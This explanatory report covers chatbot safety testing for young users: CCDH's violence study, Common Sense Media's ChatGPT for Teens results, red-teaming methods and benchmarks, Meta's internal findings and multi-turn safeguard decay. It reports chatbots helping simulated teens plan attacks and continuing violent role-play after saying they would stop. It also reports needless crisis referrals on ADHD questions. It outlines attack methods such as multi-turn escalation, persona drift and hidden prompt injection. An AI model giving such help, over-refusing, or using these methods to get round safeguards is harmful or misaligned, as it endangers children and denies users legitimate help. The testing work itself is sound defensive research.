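CCDH's next large test, run with CNN and published in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*, compared chatbots with one another. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika in November and December 2025. They used accounts in the United States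 and Ireland, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website.

In each scenario, the supposed teenager showed signs of distress and violent intent, then asked about possible targets and weapons. The security association ASIS International reports that the researchers planted clues to the motive in the earlier messages, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner). Many questions about a place or a weapon are harmless by themselves, so the test largely measured whether a chatbot would connect such a question with the user's earlier messages.

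According to the data-graphics site Voronoi, the researchers sorted the replies into three groups by whether the chatbot gave usable help. They also recorded whether it discouraged the user. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines discouragement as recognising the violent intent and warning of safety, moral or legal consequences.

Perplexity gave usable help in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude did so in 31% and refused in 68%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its replies. In its summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH also reports that Character.AI actively encouraged violence.

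The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* gives the total number of replies as 720. If these were spread evenly, each chatbot gave 72 replies, or four per scenario. This fits Claude's published percentages, since 49 refusals out of 72 make 68% and 22 helpful replies make 31%. Claude's 76% for discouraging users would then be 55 replies, six more than it refused, so at least five replies must have discouraged the user and helped anyway. A chatbot can evidently discourage users often and still give help it should withhold, so CCDH was right to score the two separately.

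The New Republic reports that the chatbots supported violence 80% of the time on average, while the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* gives three-quarters, with discouragement in 12% of cases. The average isn't very informative, because individual chatbots ranged from 31% to 100%. Claude accounts for more than half of the 12%, and the other nine chatbots discouraged the user in about 5% of replies on average.

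The comparison between products is the strongest part of the study. With 72 replies each to the same scenarios, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 31% and 100%. It would be harder to rank two chatbots five points apart. The products also do different jobs. Perplexity is built to search the web and report what it finds, so it may have more precise locations available than a companion app like Replika. Although this doesn't excuse Perplexity's score, it might partly explain it.

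One pair of results suggests that the instructions and filters a company adds to a model matter a lot. Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, while ChatGPT helped in more than half of its replies. Gizmodo calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning that it runs on OpenAI's technology. If Gizmodo is right, Snapchat's additions may explain the difference, although the two products could also have been using different versions of the model.

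According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, Meta replied that it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. CCDH could check these claims by running the 18 scenarios again. In May 2026, Better Internet for Kids mentioned plans to test ChatGPT 6. Character.AI replied that its disclaimers tell users all conversations are fictional. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about a character's violent talk, but it doesn't help if the character has supplied a real address.

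### The same prompts before and after a launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. This gave the institute an unusual chance to compare results before and after the launch, and it ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. About half of its 4,000-odd prompts came from the first round.

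The mental-health part has the most careful design of the four studies. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and judged that 201 warranted pointing the user to a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust that standard after seeing the replies. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the user to a particular kind of professional, mentioned a general medical resource or suggested talking to a trusted adult. At least three experts also scored the quality of each response.

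Common Sense Media gives these results for the 201 prompts, all sent from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
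| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline correctly reports that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals, but ChatGPT had already missed 23% of them before the launch. On 201 prompts, the change from 77% to 74% is about six replies, which ordinary variation between runs could produce. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because it was so uneven. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts. Swings that large suggest changed instructions or a changed model.

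The institute also has five "Red Lines", which cover severe harms such as the sexual exploitation of minors or help with suicide. A product must point the user to a resource in at least 95% of the cases that warrant one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on delusional or manic beliefs. For suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88% both before and after the launch. Failing a single Red Line is enough to give a product the worst rating on the institute's safety principle.

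The institute reports that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests, although "Red Line" suggests that it had helped someone hurt themselves. The chatbot generally withheld methods and dangerous diet plans, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It failed because it too often didn't mention a hotline or a professional. A reply that refused to help, explained the danger and told the child to speak to her mother would still count as a miss, since a trusted adult isn't one of the three resources.

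Under CCDH's rule, that same reply would be harmless, because CCDH counted dangerous help that the model gave, while the institute counted useful help that the model left out. The 53% from 2025 and the 26% from 2026 therefore don't show that ChatGPT had become twice as safe, even though both concern children in similar trouble. The institute's other findings do suggest that ChatGPT had become much better at withholding dangerous instructions.

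Other safeguards also held up, including the refusal of romantic and sexual role-play, which predated the teen version. ChatGPT was less consistent in milder cases. It turned down open declarations of affection but went along when a tester acted like a jealous partner. In violent role-play, it sometimes wrote that it wouldn't continue and then continued. The institute also tested for excessive caution. None of its 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them, which could teach teenagers to ignore the referrals.

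Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so some of the before-and-after differences might have nothing to do with the teen version. Running the same prompts on adults' accounts in both periods would have helped, because those accounts didn't get the new teen settings. If hotline referrals had fallen there too, a change to the model would be the likelier cause. The institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. Agreement matters little when scoring whether a reply names a hotline, but more when judging tone.

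### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI mainly objected that a parent's account can't receive alerts until about three hours after linking. The institute's dedicated test had used more than a dozen new accounts and four personas, each built around suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The personas made explicit disclosures from early on, but none triggered an alert.

The institute answered that only some of its accounts fell within that period, but didn't say how many had been linked for longer. Even two would be worrying, given how explicit the conversations were. OpenAI has since added the three-hour requirement to its help page, so parents who set up the controls before then were less likely to know about it.

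The institute also argues that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single message. Its evidence is that all four alerts it received were on accounts with long histories. On the account it used after the launch, testers sent 251 prompts that warranted a crisis resource and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant subject. On the account from before the launch, they sent 541 such prompts and also received two alerts, but these came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

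Those accounts had also been in use far longer than the new ones, so their parental links may have been active for longer. The test can't separate the two explanations, but testing an account that had been linked for a week and never used would. If the first explicit disclosure on that account brought an alert, the history theory would be wrong. The institute also warns that a teenager with months of ordinary homework chats may be no better protected than a new user. That is plausible, but none of the accounts in its alert test had that kind of history.

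OpenAI announced alerts for disordered eating in August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so the personas with eating disorders could not have triggered one before then, however long the accounts had been linked.

The institute learned of the three-hour rule because it sent OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors, while keeping control of its findings and ratings. Otherwise, it would have published the result of its alert test without mentioning the rule, which may explain part of that result.

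## How does systematic red-teaming work?

A developer testing its own chatbot can find out how an alert works without waiting for another company to explain it. It can also test the model before release, switch filters and system prompts on and off, send the same attack thousands of times and change the model afterwards. Developers do much of this work through systematic red-teaming. Outsiders can follow the same procedure, though usually with less access.

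### From threat model to retest

A red team starts with the threat model because most later choices depend on it. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons, assumes a "naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent" who writes in English to a general-purpose chatbot. Malicious and vulnerable users need different tests. Someone who wants to hurt another person will probably disguise the request and try again after a refusal, while someone in crisis may state the problem plainly. If the team sends only disguised requests, it won't learn how the model responds to the person in crisis.

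The team then lists the harms and decides what counts as each one. MLCommons counts a response as child sexual exploitation if it contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses the sexual abuse of anyone under 18. A rule that covered only practical help for an abuser would exclude much of what the reporters and campaign groups found.

Developers sometimes change these categories between models. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the test results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) added a category for illegal and controlled substances and separated self-harm from disordered eating. It also merged its tests on grooming and on sexualising children. After such changes, readers can compare the new category scores with older ones only if the developer retests the older models.

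Testers have to turn each harm into a set of goals, the specific things an attacker will try to obtain. For disordered eating, a goal might be advice on hiding how little one eats. Experts can write the goals, another model can generate them, or the developer can take them from real users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes "Production Benchmarks" based on real conversations. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, because recent models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests.

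A good test set also includes harmless requests on the same subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic (2026) used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones in a test on elections. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused one of the legitimate ones (0.33%).

Next, the team chooses the attacks. It can ask directly, invent an innocent reason for the request, escalate over several messages, add an image or let a program revise the request after each refusal. Reporters use some of these methods too, but they usually combine them. A red team can try each method separately on every goal to find out which one gets the chatbot to comply.

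The team must also record exactly what it attacked. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share one model but have different safeguards, so the company notes which product it used in each test. A complete record would include the system prompt, the filters, the temperature and the number of tries as well.

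A judge, usually a language model or a classifier, then scores the replies against a written criterion. On the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI checks whether the model wrote or did anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, it scores whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. A flirtatious reply to a teenager would fail the policy standard but probably pass the harm standard. Because judges make mistakes, people should read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge passed.

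Finally, the team reports the results for each category, fixes what it can and tests again. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter, change the system prompt or cancel the release. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had and could improve on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and said it was working on the training of future models. A new system prompt is quick to write, but it doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's app, because that company writes its own system prompt and would have to solve the problem again.

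A retest needs both old and new attacks. The old ones show whether the fix worked and whether a later change has undone it. New ones help show whether the model has learned to recognise the harm or only the wording of the attacks it was trained on. For this reason, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Threats also change, so Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5.

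### Crowd workers, experts and the public

At first, people did most chatbot red-teaming by hand. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowd workers to talk a chatbot into harmful replies. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated how well the attack had gone. The team collected 38,961 attacks and used the workers' choices to train a model that scored replies for harm.

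Ganguli and colleagues compared four kinds of chatbot at three sizes. Among those trained with human feedback, larger versions were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. The hardest to attack at any size was a system that generated 16 possible replies and used the ones that the scoring model rated least harmful. This was partly because its replies were evasive, which also made it less useful. For this reason, developers now commonly measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful replies.

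Anthropic still pays crowd workers, through outside platforms, for safety evaluations and adversarial testing. But a crowd worker may not notice that a diet plan is dangerous or that a sympathetic reply is reinforcing a delusion, so developers also use experts. Anthropic's policy experts write the instructions for some of its simulated attackers. Outside evaluators test versions of Anthropic's models with and without harmlessness training, although the company ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

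Public exercises bring in people whom a company wouldn't think to hire. At DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make models from several companies break their rules. They picked tasks from a list and earned points for successes. A group that large and varied will probably think of attacks that a small team would miss. However, a points system and a 50-minute limit favour quick failures over the kind that emerged in Kevin Roose's long conversation with Bing.

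### Attacks written by another model

Human testers are slow and expensive, and reading abusive material all day is unpleasant. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write the questions instead. For each test, the model wrote a question, the target chatbot answered it, and a classifier scored the answer for offensive language. Without being given any example questions, the model wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (about 3.7%) drew offensive replies.

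The team then trained the attacker further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. One version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but over three-quarters of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. An automated attacker can therefore achieve a high success rate while trying very few kinds of question. Developers need to reward variety as well as success, or they will keep finding the same flaw.

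OpenAI has since extended this approach by training an attacker called GPT-Red to generate attacks, then training its models to resist them. It also uses attackers that read each reply and change their strategy over several turns. It reports how often a model resists every attack within a set number of attempts, which is a much stricter standard than the model's average success against single attempts.

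Anthropic uses other models to play users. In a test of Haiku 5.5 on elections, a simulated user tried over several messages to get it to break the rules. Every reply was appropriate in 99% of the API conversations, and the figure for claude.ai was 98%. Simulated users cost little and can continue indefinitely, but they write like language models. A real user, such as a distressed 14-year-old, may be vaguer, change the subject or stop replying.

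Anthropic has also used real conversations to test how its models handle self-harm. In a technique called prefilling, a newer Claude model continues a conversation that a user shared anonymously through the feedback button, often one containing poor replies from an older Claude model. The newer model treats the old replies as its own, which makes changing course harder. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover from a bad conversation, rather than how often a new conversation goes wrong.

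### Fixed benchmarks

When every team writes its own attacks, nobody can tell whether one model is safer than another or merely faced an easier test. *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika and colleagues, addressed this with a shared set of 510 harmful behaviours for attacks to aim at and a standard way to judge whether an attack succeeded. The team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all of them. Larger models weren't consistently more robust than smaller ones.

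The team also fixed the length of the replies it scored, because cutting them off earlier or later changed the success rate. Details like this can cause two apparently identical tests to produce different results. HarmBench had categories for subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and copyright, but none devoted to child safety or self-harm. AILuminate has both, which makes it more relevant to consumer chatbots.

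A fixed benchmark becomes less useful over time. Once developers can see the prompts, they may train on them deliberately or by accident, and newer models eventually get nearly everything right. MLCommons therefore keeps its official prompts secret and publishes a separate practice set. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for hidden instructions because recent models had scored so well that the results no longer showed differences between them.

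Public institutes also help write benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute and what was then called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation created one with the security company Gray Swan. It measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task. Anthropic reports that an attacker had an 83.2% chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, but a 7.1% chance against Haiku 5.5.

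That 7.1% is an average across tasks of very different difficulty. The figure was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use, and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The last figure matters more than the average to a customer who wants the model to click through websites. The benchmark doesn't test whether a companion chatbot will flirt with a child, so a good score doesn't resolve the concerns that reporters and campaign groups raised.

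### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

OpenAI comes closest to those concerns in its tests for users under 18. For GPT-6 Astra, it switched on the protections for teenagers and ran difficult conversations in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. It warns that the scores are not estimates of how often these failures happen in normal use.

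The gains over earlier models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and its attackers wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to break past models. Those models were bound to do poorly, and a new model with different weaknesses might do better even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores on the jailbreak prompts are expected. Using an attacker that played no part in Astra's training doesn't remove this bias, because that attacker was also trying to break the older models. A fairer comparison would add new attacks written against Astra and run them on both Astra and the older models.

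Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT mentioned crisis hotlines less often after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. This finding and OpenAI's results could both be right, even if they came from the same model. OpenAI mainly measures whether a reply breaks its policies, while the institute checked whether it named a resource. The institute also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers in difficulty to turn to parents, teachers, counsellors and other trusted people, which OpenAI trains its models to do.

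Anthropic reports results for specific subjects. In Anthropic's API tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to 95.64% of single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes the new score as slightly lower, but the share of harmful replies rose from 3.1% to 4.4%, an increase of about 40%. On claude.ai, the difference was within the margin of error, and Opus 5.5 refused none of the harmless questions about nutrition, recovery and body image.

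Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. According to *Section 8*, Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful single requests across all categories, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate of harmful replies was nearly three times that of Opus 4.6, though still only about 2%.

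Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the system prompt on claude.ai improved the results. Anthropic also found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety and user wellbeing, but Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be in harm-reduction conversations, which aim to make a risky behaviour less dangerous. A judge that only labels replies harmful or harmless could easily miss that problem.

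Developers generally keep the test conversations private. Anthropic describes its disordered-eating requests by type, and OpenAI describes its under-18 tests by category. This is reasonable because a published list of successful attacks would help attackers, and some of the material comes from real users. But it also means outsiders can't check whether a request labeled "harmful" was dangerous or whether a reply labeled "safe" was helpful.

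### What Meta did with its results

Meta appears in three episodes that show how differently a company can use such tests. In February 2026, a court in New Mexico saw some of the company's internal results, which Meta had handed over in a lawsuit. The state's attorney general had accused it of failing to protect underage users, which Meta denies, and the jury trial ran from 9 February to 25 March, according to Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026). Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who served as an expert witness, presented a red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. Axios published its failure rates:

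| Category in Meta's report | Failure rate |
|---|---:|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Early accounts treated these as results for chatbots that people were using. Axios first wrote that Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies almost two-thirds of the time. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* gave the rate as up to 67% and didn't mention that Meta might not have released the product. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reported McCoy's broader claim that Meta had released chatbot features without testing them properly.

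After the Axios article appeared, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone disputed this account on X, writing, "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product." If so, the figures describe a product that no teenager used, and red-teaming worked as intended. McCoy, however, had testified that the document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed". Part of the dispute concerned AI Studio, Meta's tool for building characters. The Wall Street Journal had found that users had been making characters with Meta's tools for months before the report, so if the report concerned AI Studio, Stone must have meant a version or feature that Meta held back. A release record for the exact version tested would show whether it was launched.

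Failure rates above 50% are striking even for an unreleased product, but their meaning depends on the prompts. They are alarming if Meta's red team sent the sort of messages that teenagers ordinarily write, but unsurprising if it used attacks that it already knew to be effective. Comparing the 54.8% with Anthropic's 98.6% for self-harm doesn't show how much safer Claude is, because the two companies used different prompts and rules. The report is still good evidence that Meta knew by June 2025 that this product often broke Meta's policies on the most serious subjects.

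Meta also tested its rivals' chatbots. The contractors who posed as minors on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI were part of a project known internally as "Cannes", WIRED reported. Hundreds of workers at a company called Covalen sent text and images from the fake accounts and copied the replies into spreadsheets. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* reports that they sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. One spreadsheet contained 3,748 prompts, hundreds of them about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The project was still active on 21 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*.

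That one round was more than ten times the size of Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. It used teenagers' accounts on the actual products, which many large studies don't do. But WIRED found no evidence of whether or how Meta used the replies, and reported no failure rates. A Covalen document called the work "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking". Meta told WIRED that such testing is standard in the industry and that it does not train its models on competitors' replies.

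The companies did not know that Meta was testing their chatbots. In The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, Character.AI objects that the testing broke its terms of service, OpenAI says it is looking into the matter, and Google says it did not approve the tests. Secrecy keeps a rival from preparing for a test, but it also meant that the companies had no chance to fix what the contractors found unless Meta told them. One former worker told WIRED that staff feared their work might cause a chatbot to generate child sexual abuse material, or lead them to save it in their records.

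At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, Meta's chatbot was far less likely to misbehave than its competitors, but it was also more boring, The Wall Street Journal reported. After the conference, product managers told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, this complaint led to Meta's exception for romantic role-play.

Nothing in the Journal's account suggests that the DEF CON result was wrong. Meta's leaders apparently accepted that the chatbot was hard to provoke and disliked what that meant for the product. Executives can disagree about whether a low failure rate means a chatbot is ready or too cautious to attract users. The test can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't measure how much risk to children a company should accept for a livelier product.

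### The charge of security theater

Critics have asked whether red-teaming makes chatbots safer or mainly makes companies look responsible. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed real exercises and a large body of research and found that the purpose of the exercises was often vague. Teams also differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what they disclosed and what they did with the results. A company could therefore announce that it had "red-teamed" a model after months of expert work or after a few afternoons of testing.

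Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater. They accepted that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it effectively in private, but objected that the public usually had too little information to tell good work from bad.

Developers can answer part of this with their recent reports. OpenAI now states which tests it runs without the product's safeguards, where the prompts come from and why the scores don't represent normal use. It also gives margins of error for its fixed jailbreak tests. Anthropic publishes results that make a new model look worse than an old one, which a company interested only in appearances would probably leave out. If Stone's account is right, Meta dropped a product because of its red team's findings.

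These replies are reasonable, but they don't close the gap Feffer and colleagues saw in the decisions that follow a test. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic defines thresholds and attaches safeguards to them. In its summaries on self-harm and eating disorders, it mostly compares a model with earlier models, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is good enough. OpenAI writes that its tests check whether a model "meets our safety bar", but gives no figure for the bar there. Common Sense Media's 95% rule for crisis resources may be too strict or too lenient, but anyone can see when a product fails it.

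Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams no longer question the whole plan. Better reporting wouldn't solve this problem, because red teams often score replies against the company's own policy. Once Meta had made its exception for romantic role-play, a tester who applied the policy faithfully could have recorded an explicit conversation of that kind as a pass.

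## Why do long conversations and special modes change the result?

A red team can also miss a chatbot's faults by ending its conversations too soon. Many standard tests send one message and score one reply, but Bing's chatbot only began declaring its love for Kevin Roose about an hour into their conversation.

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI didn't say how many messages that takes or how often it happens.

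A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its safeguards never weaken, just as repeating a single prompt does. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 51 replies would have a 93% chance of including at least one harmful reply. To show that safeguards weaken, a tester has to find that later replies fail more often than earlier ones.

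### Scoring every reply

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they had each side write two alternative messages at every step and scored every branch. They then ran 2,500 longer conversations for each model and request.

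| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, the safe share fell more over the first six replies than over the next 45. Testers with a small budget could therefore have found most of the decline by stopping after six replies.

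Salmani and Lewis call the experiment a proof of concept. Two requests can't show how common the decline is, and the models ran without a commercial product's filters. The simulated user also persisted for 51 replies, which few real users would do. A single classifier labelled all the replies, so hostile messages earlier in a conversation may have affected how it judged later replies.

### What OpenAI has changed

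A week after its August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

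In May 2026, OpenAI described a further change in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later chat if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take more account of context. In long single conversations, its safe responses improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. In tests that spread the risk over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others.

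These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 64% to 96%. A rate of 95% can't rise by 50%, so the May tests must have been harder than earlier ones or have measured something else. OpenAI has worked on the problem, but outsiders can't calculate how often ChatGPT still fails late in a conversation.

### Why safeguards might weaken

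Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model predicts a reply that fits it, so earlier messages always influence later replies. If the model has already complied with part of a request, complying further may be the most likely continuation. Salmani and Lewis found some support for this. As the conversations went on, the classifier labeled the simulated user's messages as milder, yet the replies kept getting less safe. The latest message therefore can't fully explain the less safe replies, although a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a mild message.

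The text of a conversation may matter more than the back-and-forth itself. *M2S* (2025) reports that combining the attacker's prompts from a multi-turn attack into one message often worked as well as the conversation, and on many models worked better. In those cases, the attack didn't need the model to comply gradually over several turns.

A model first learns to predict text by many kinds of speakers, and later training teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. Role-play gives it another character to write as. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters, and found a direction in that activity that separates the assistant from characters such as ghosts and bards. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, help with code or writing kept the models close to the assistant. Therapy-like conversations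 and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt.

Lu and colleagues also assigned the model a character in one message and asked a harmful question in the next. Models whose internal activity had moved further from the assistant persona gave harmful answers more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. At a similar distance, models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel. When the team stopped the activity from moving too far from the assistant persona, harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability. The persona explanation is the best supported of those proposed, because the team changed the suspected cause and the harm went down.

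The user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so the drift doesn't prove that a persona slips steadily over an hour. Some of it may come from users writing more emotional messages as they go on, and a change of subject might return the model to its assistant persona.

Another explanation is that safety training contains too few long conversations. Salmani and Lewis note that developers mostly train models on short examples and judge isolated replies. The explanation fits OpenAI's remark about safety training degrading, but it is the least tested. OpenAI's gains in May don't show whether it is correct, because the company changed its policies and training and added summaries in the same update. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with long conversations and one without, and compare their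 replies late in a conversation.

Filters may miss a harmful conversation if they check one message at a time. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts that looked benign individually became effective attacks as part of a conversation. Checking the whole conversation together doesn't fully solve the problem, because the combined messages in *M2S* also got past specialised guardrail models, sometimes more often than the original conversations had. Companies rarely disclose how much of a conversation their filters read, so this explanation is sound in principle but hard to check for a particular product.

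Finally, instructions at the start of a conversation may lose influence as more text follows them. This matters for teen settings and companions that depend on a system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its specified personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. That model is old, and newer ones may follow their instructions for longer. Fading instructions also can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because their models had no system prompt.

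### The same goals in one message or several

Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single-turn attacks with the same goals, but the margin varies widely. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found average success rates of 24.1% over several turns and 21.0% in one. The averages were close, but some attacks worked in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, some attacks worked only as a single prompt and none worked only as a conversation.

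*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a much larger gap, with 86% success in five turns against 35% in one, but extra tries could account for most of it. If all the goals were equally hard, at least one of five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. Real goals vary in difficulty, so fresh attempts would probably do somewhat worse, and the conversation may have helped.

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attack methods on 200 HarmBench goals and 12 models. On the six commercial models, the best single-turn method had an average success rate of 33.8%, while three multi-turn methods averaged between 23.6% and 29.3%. The team's own attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to plan five-turn conversations, averaged 82.7%. It reached 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet, where no single-turn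 method exceeded 8%.

So extra turns help a skilled attacker a great deal and a clumsy one much less. Training the same attacker to use a single message would show how much of the gain came from the extra turns rather than the training.

The rules of a test also affect its result. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks with the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed again when the team used a different judge on the same conversations. A success rate from a multi-turn test therefore partly measures how long the attacker could keep searching.

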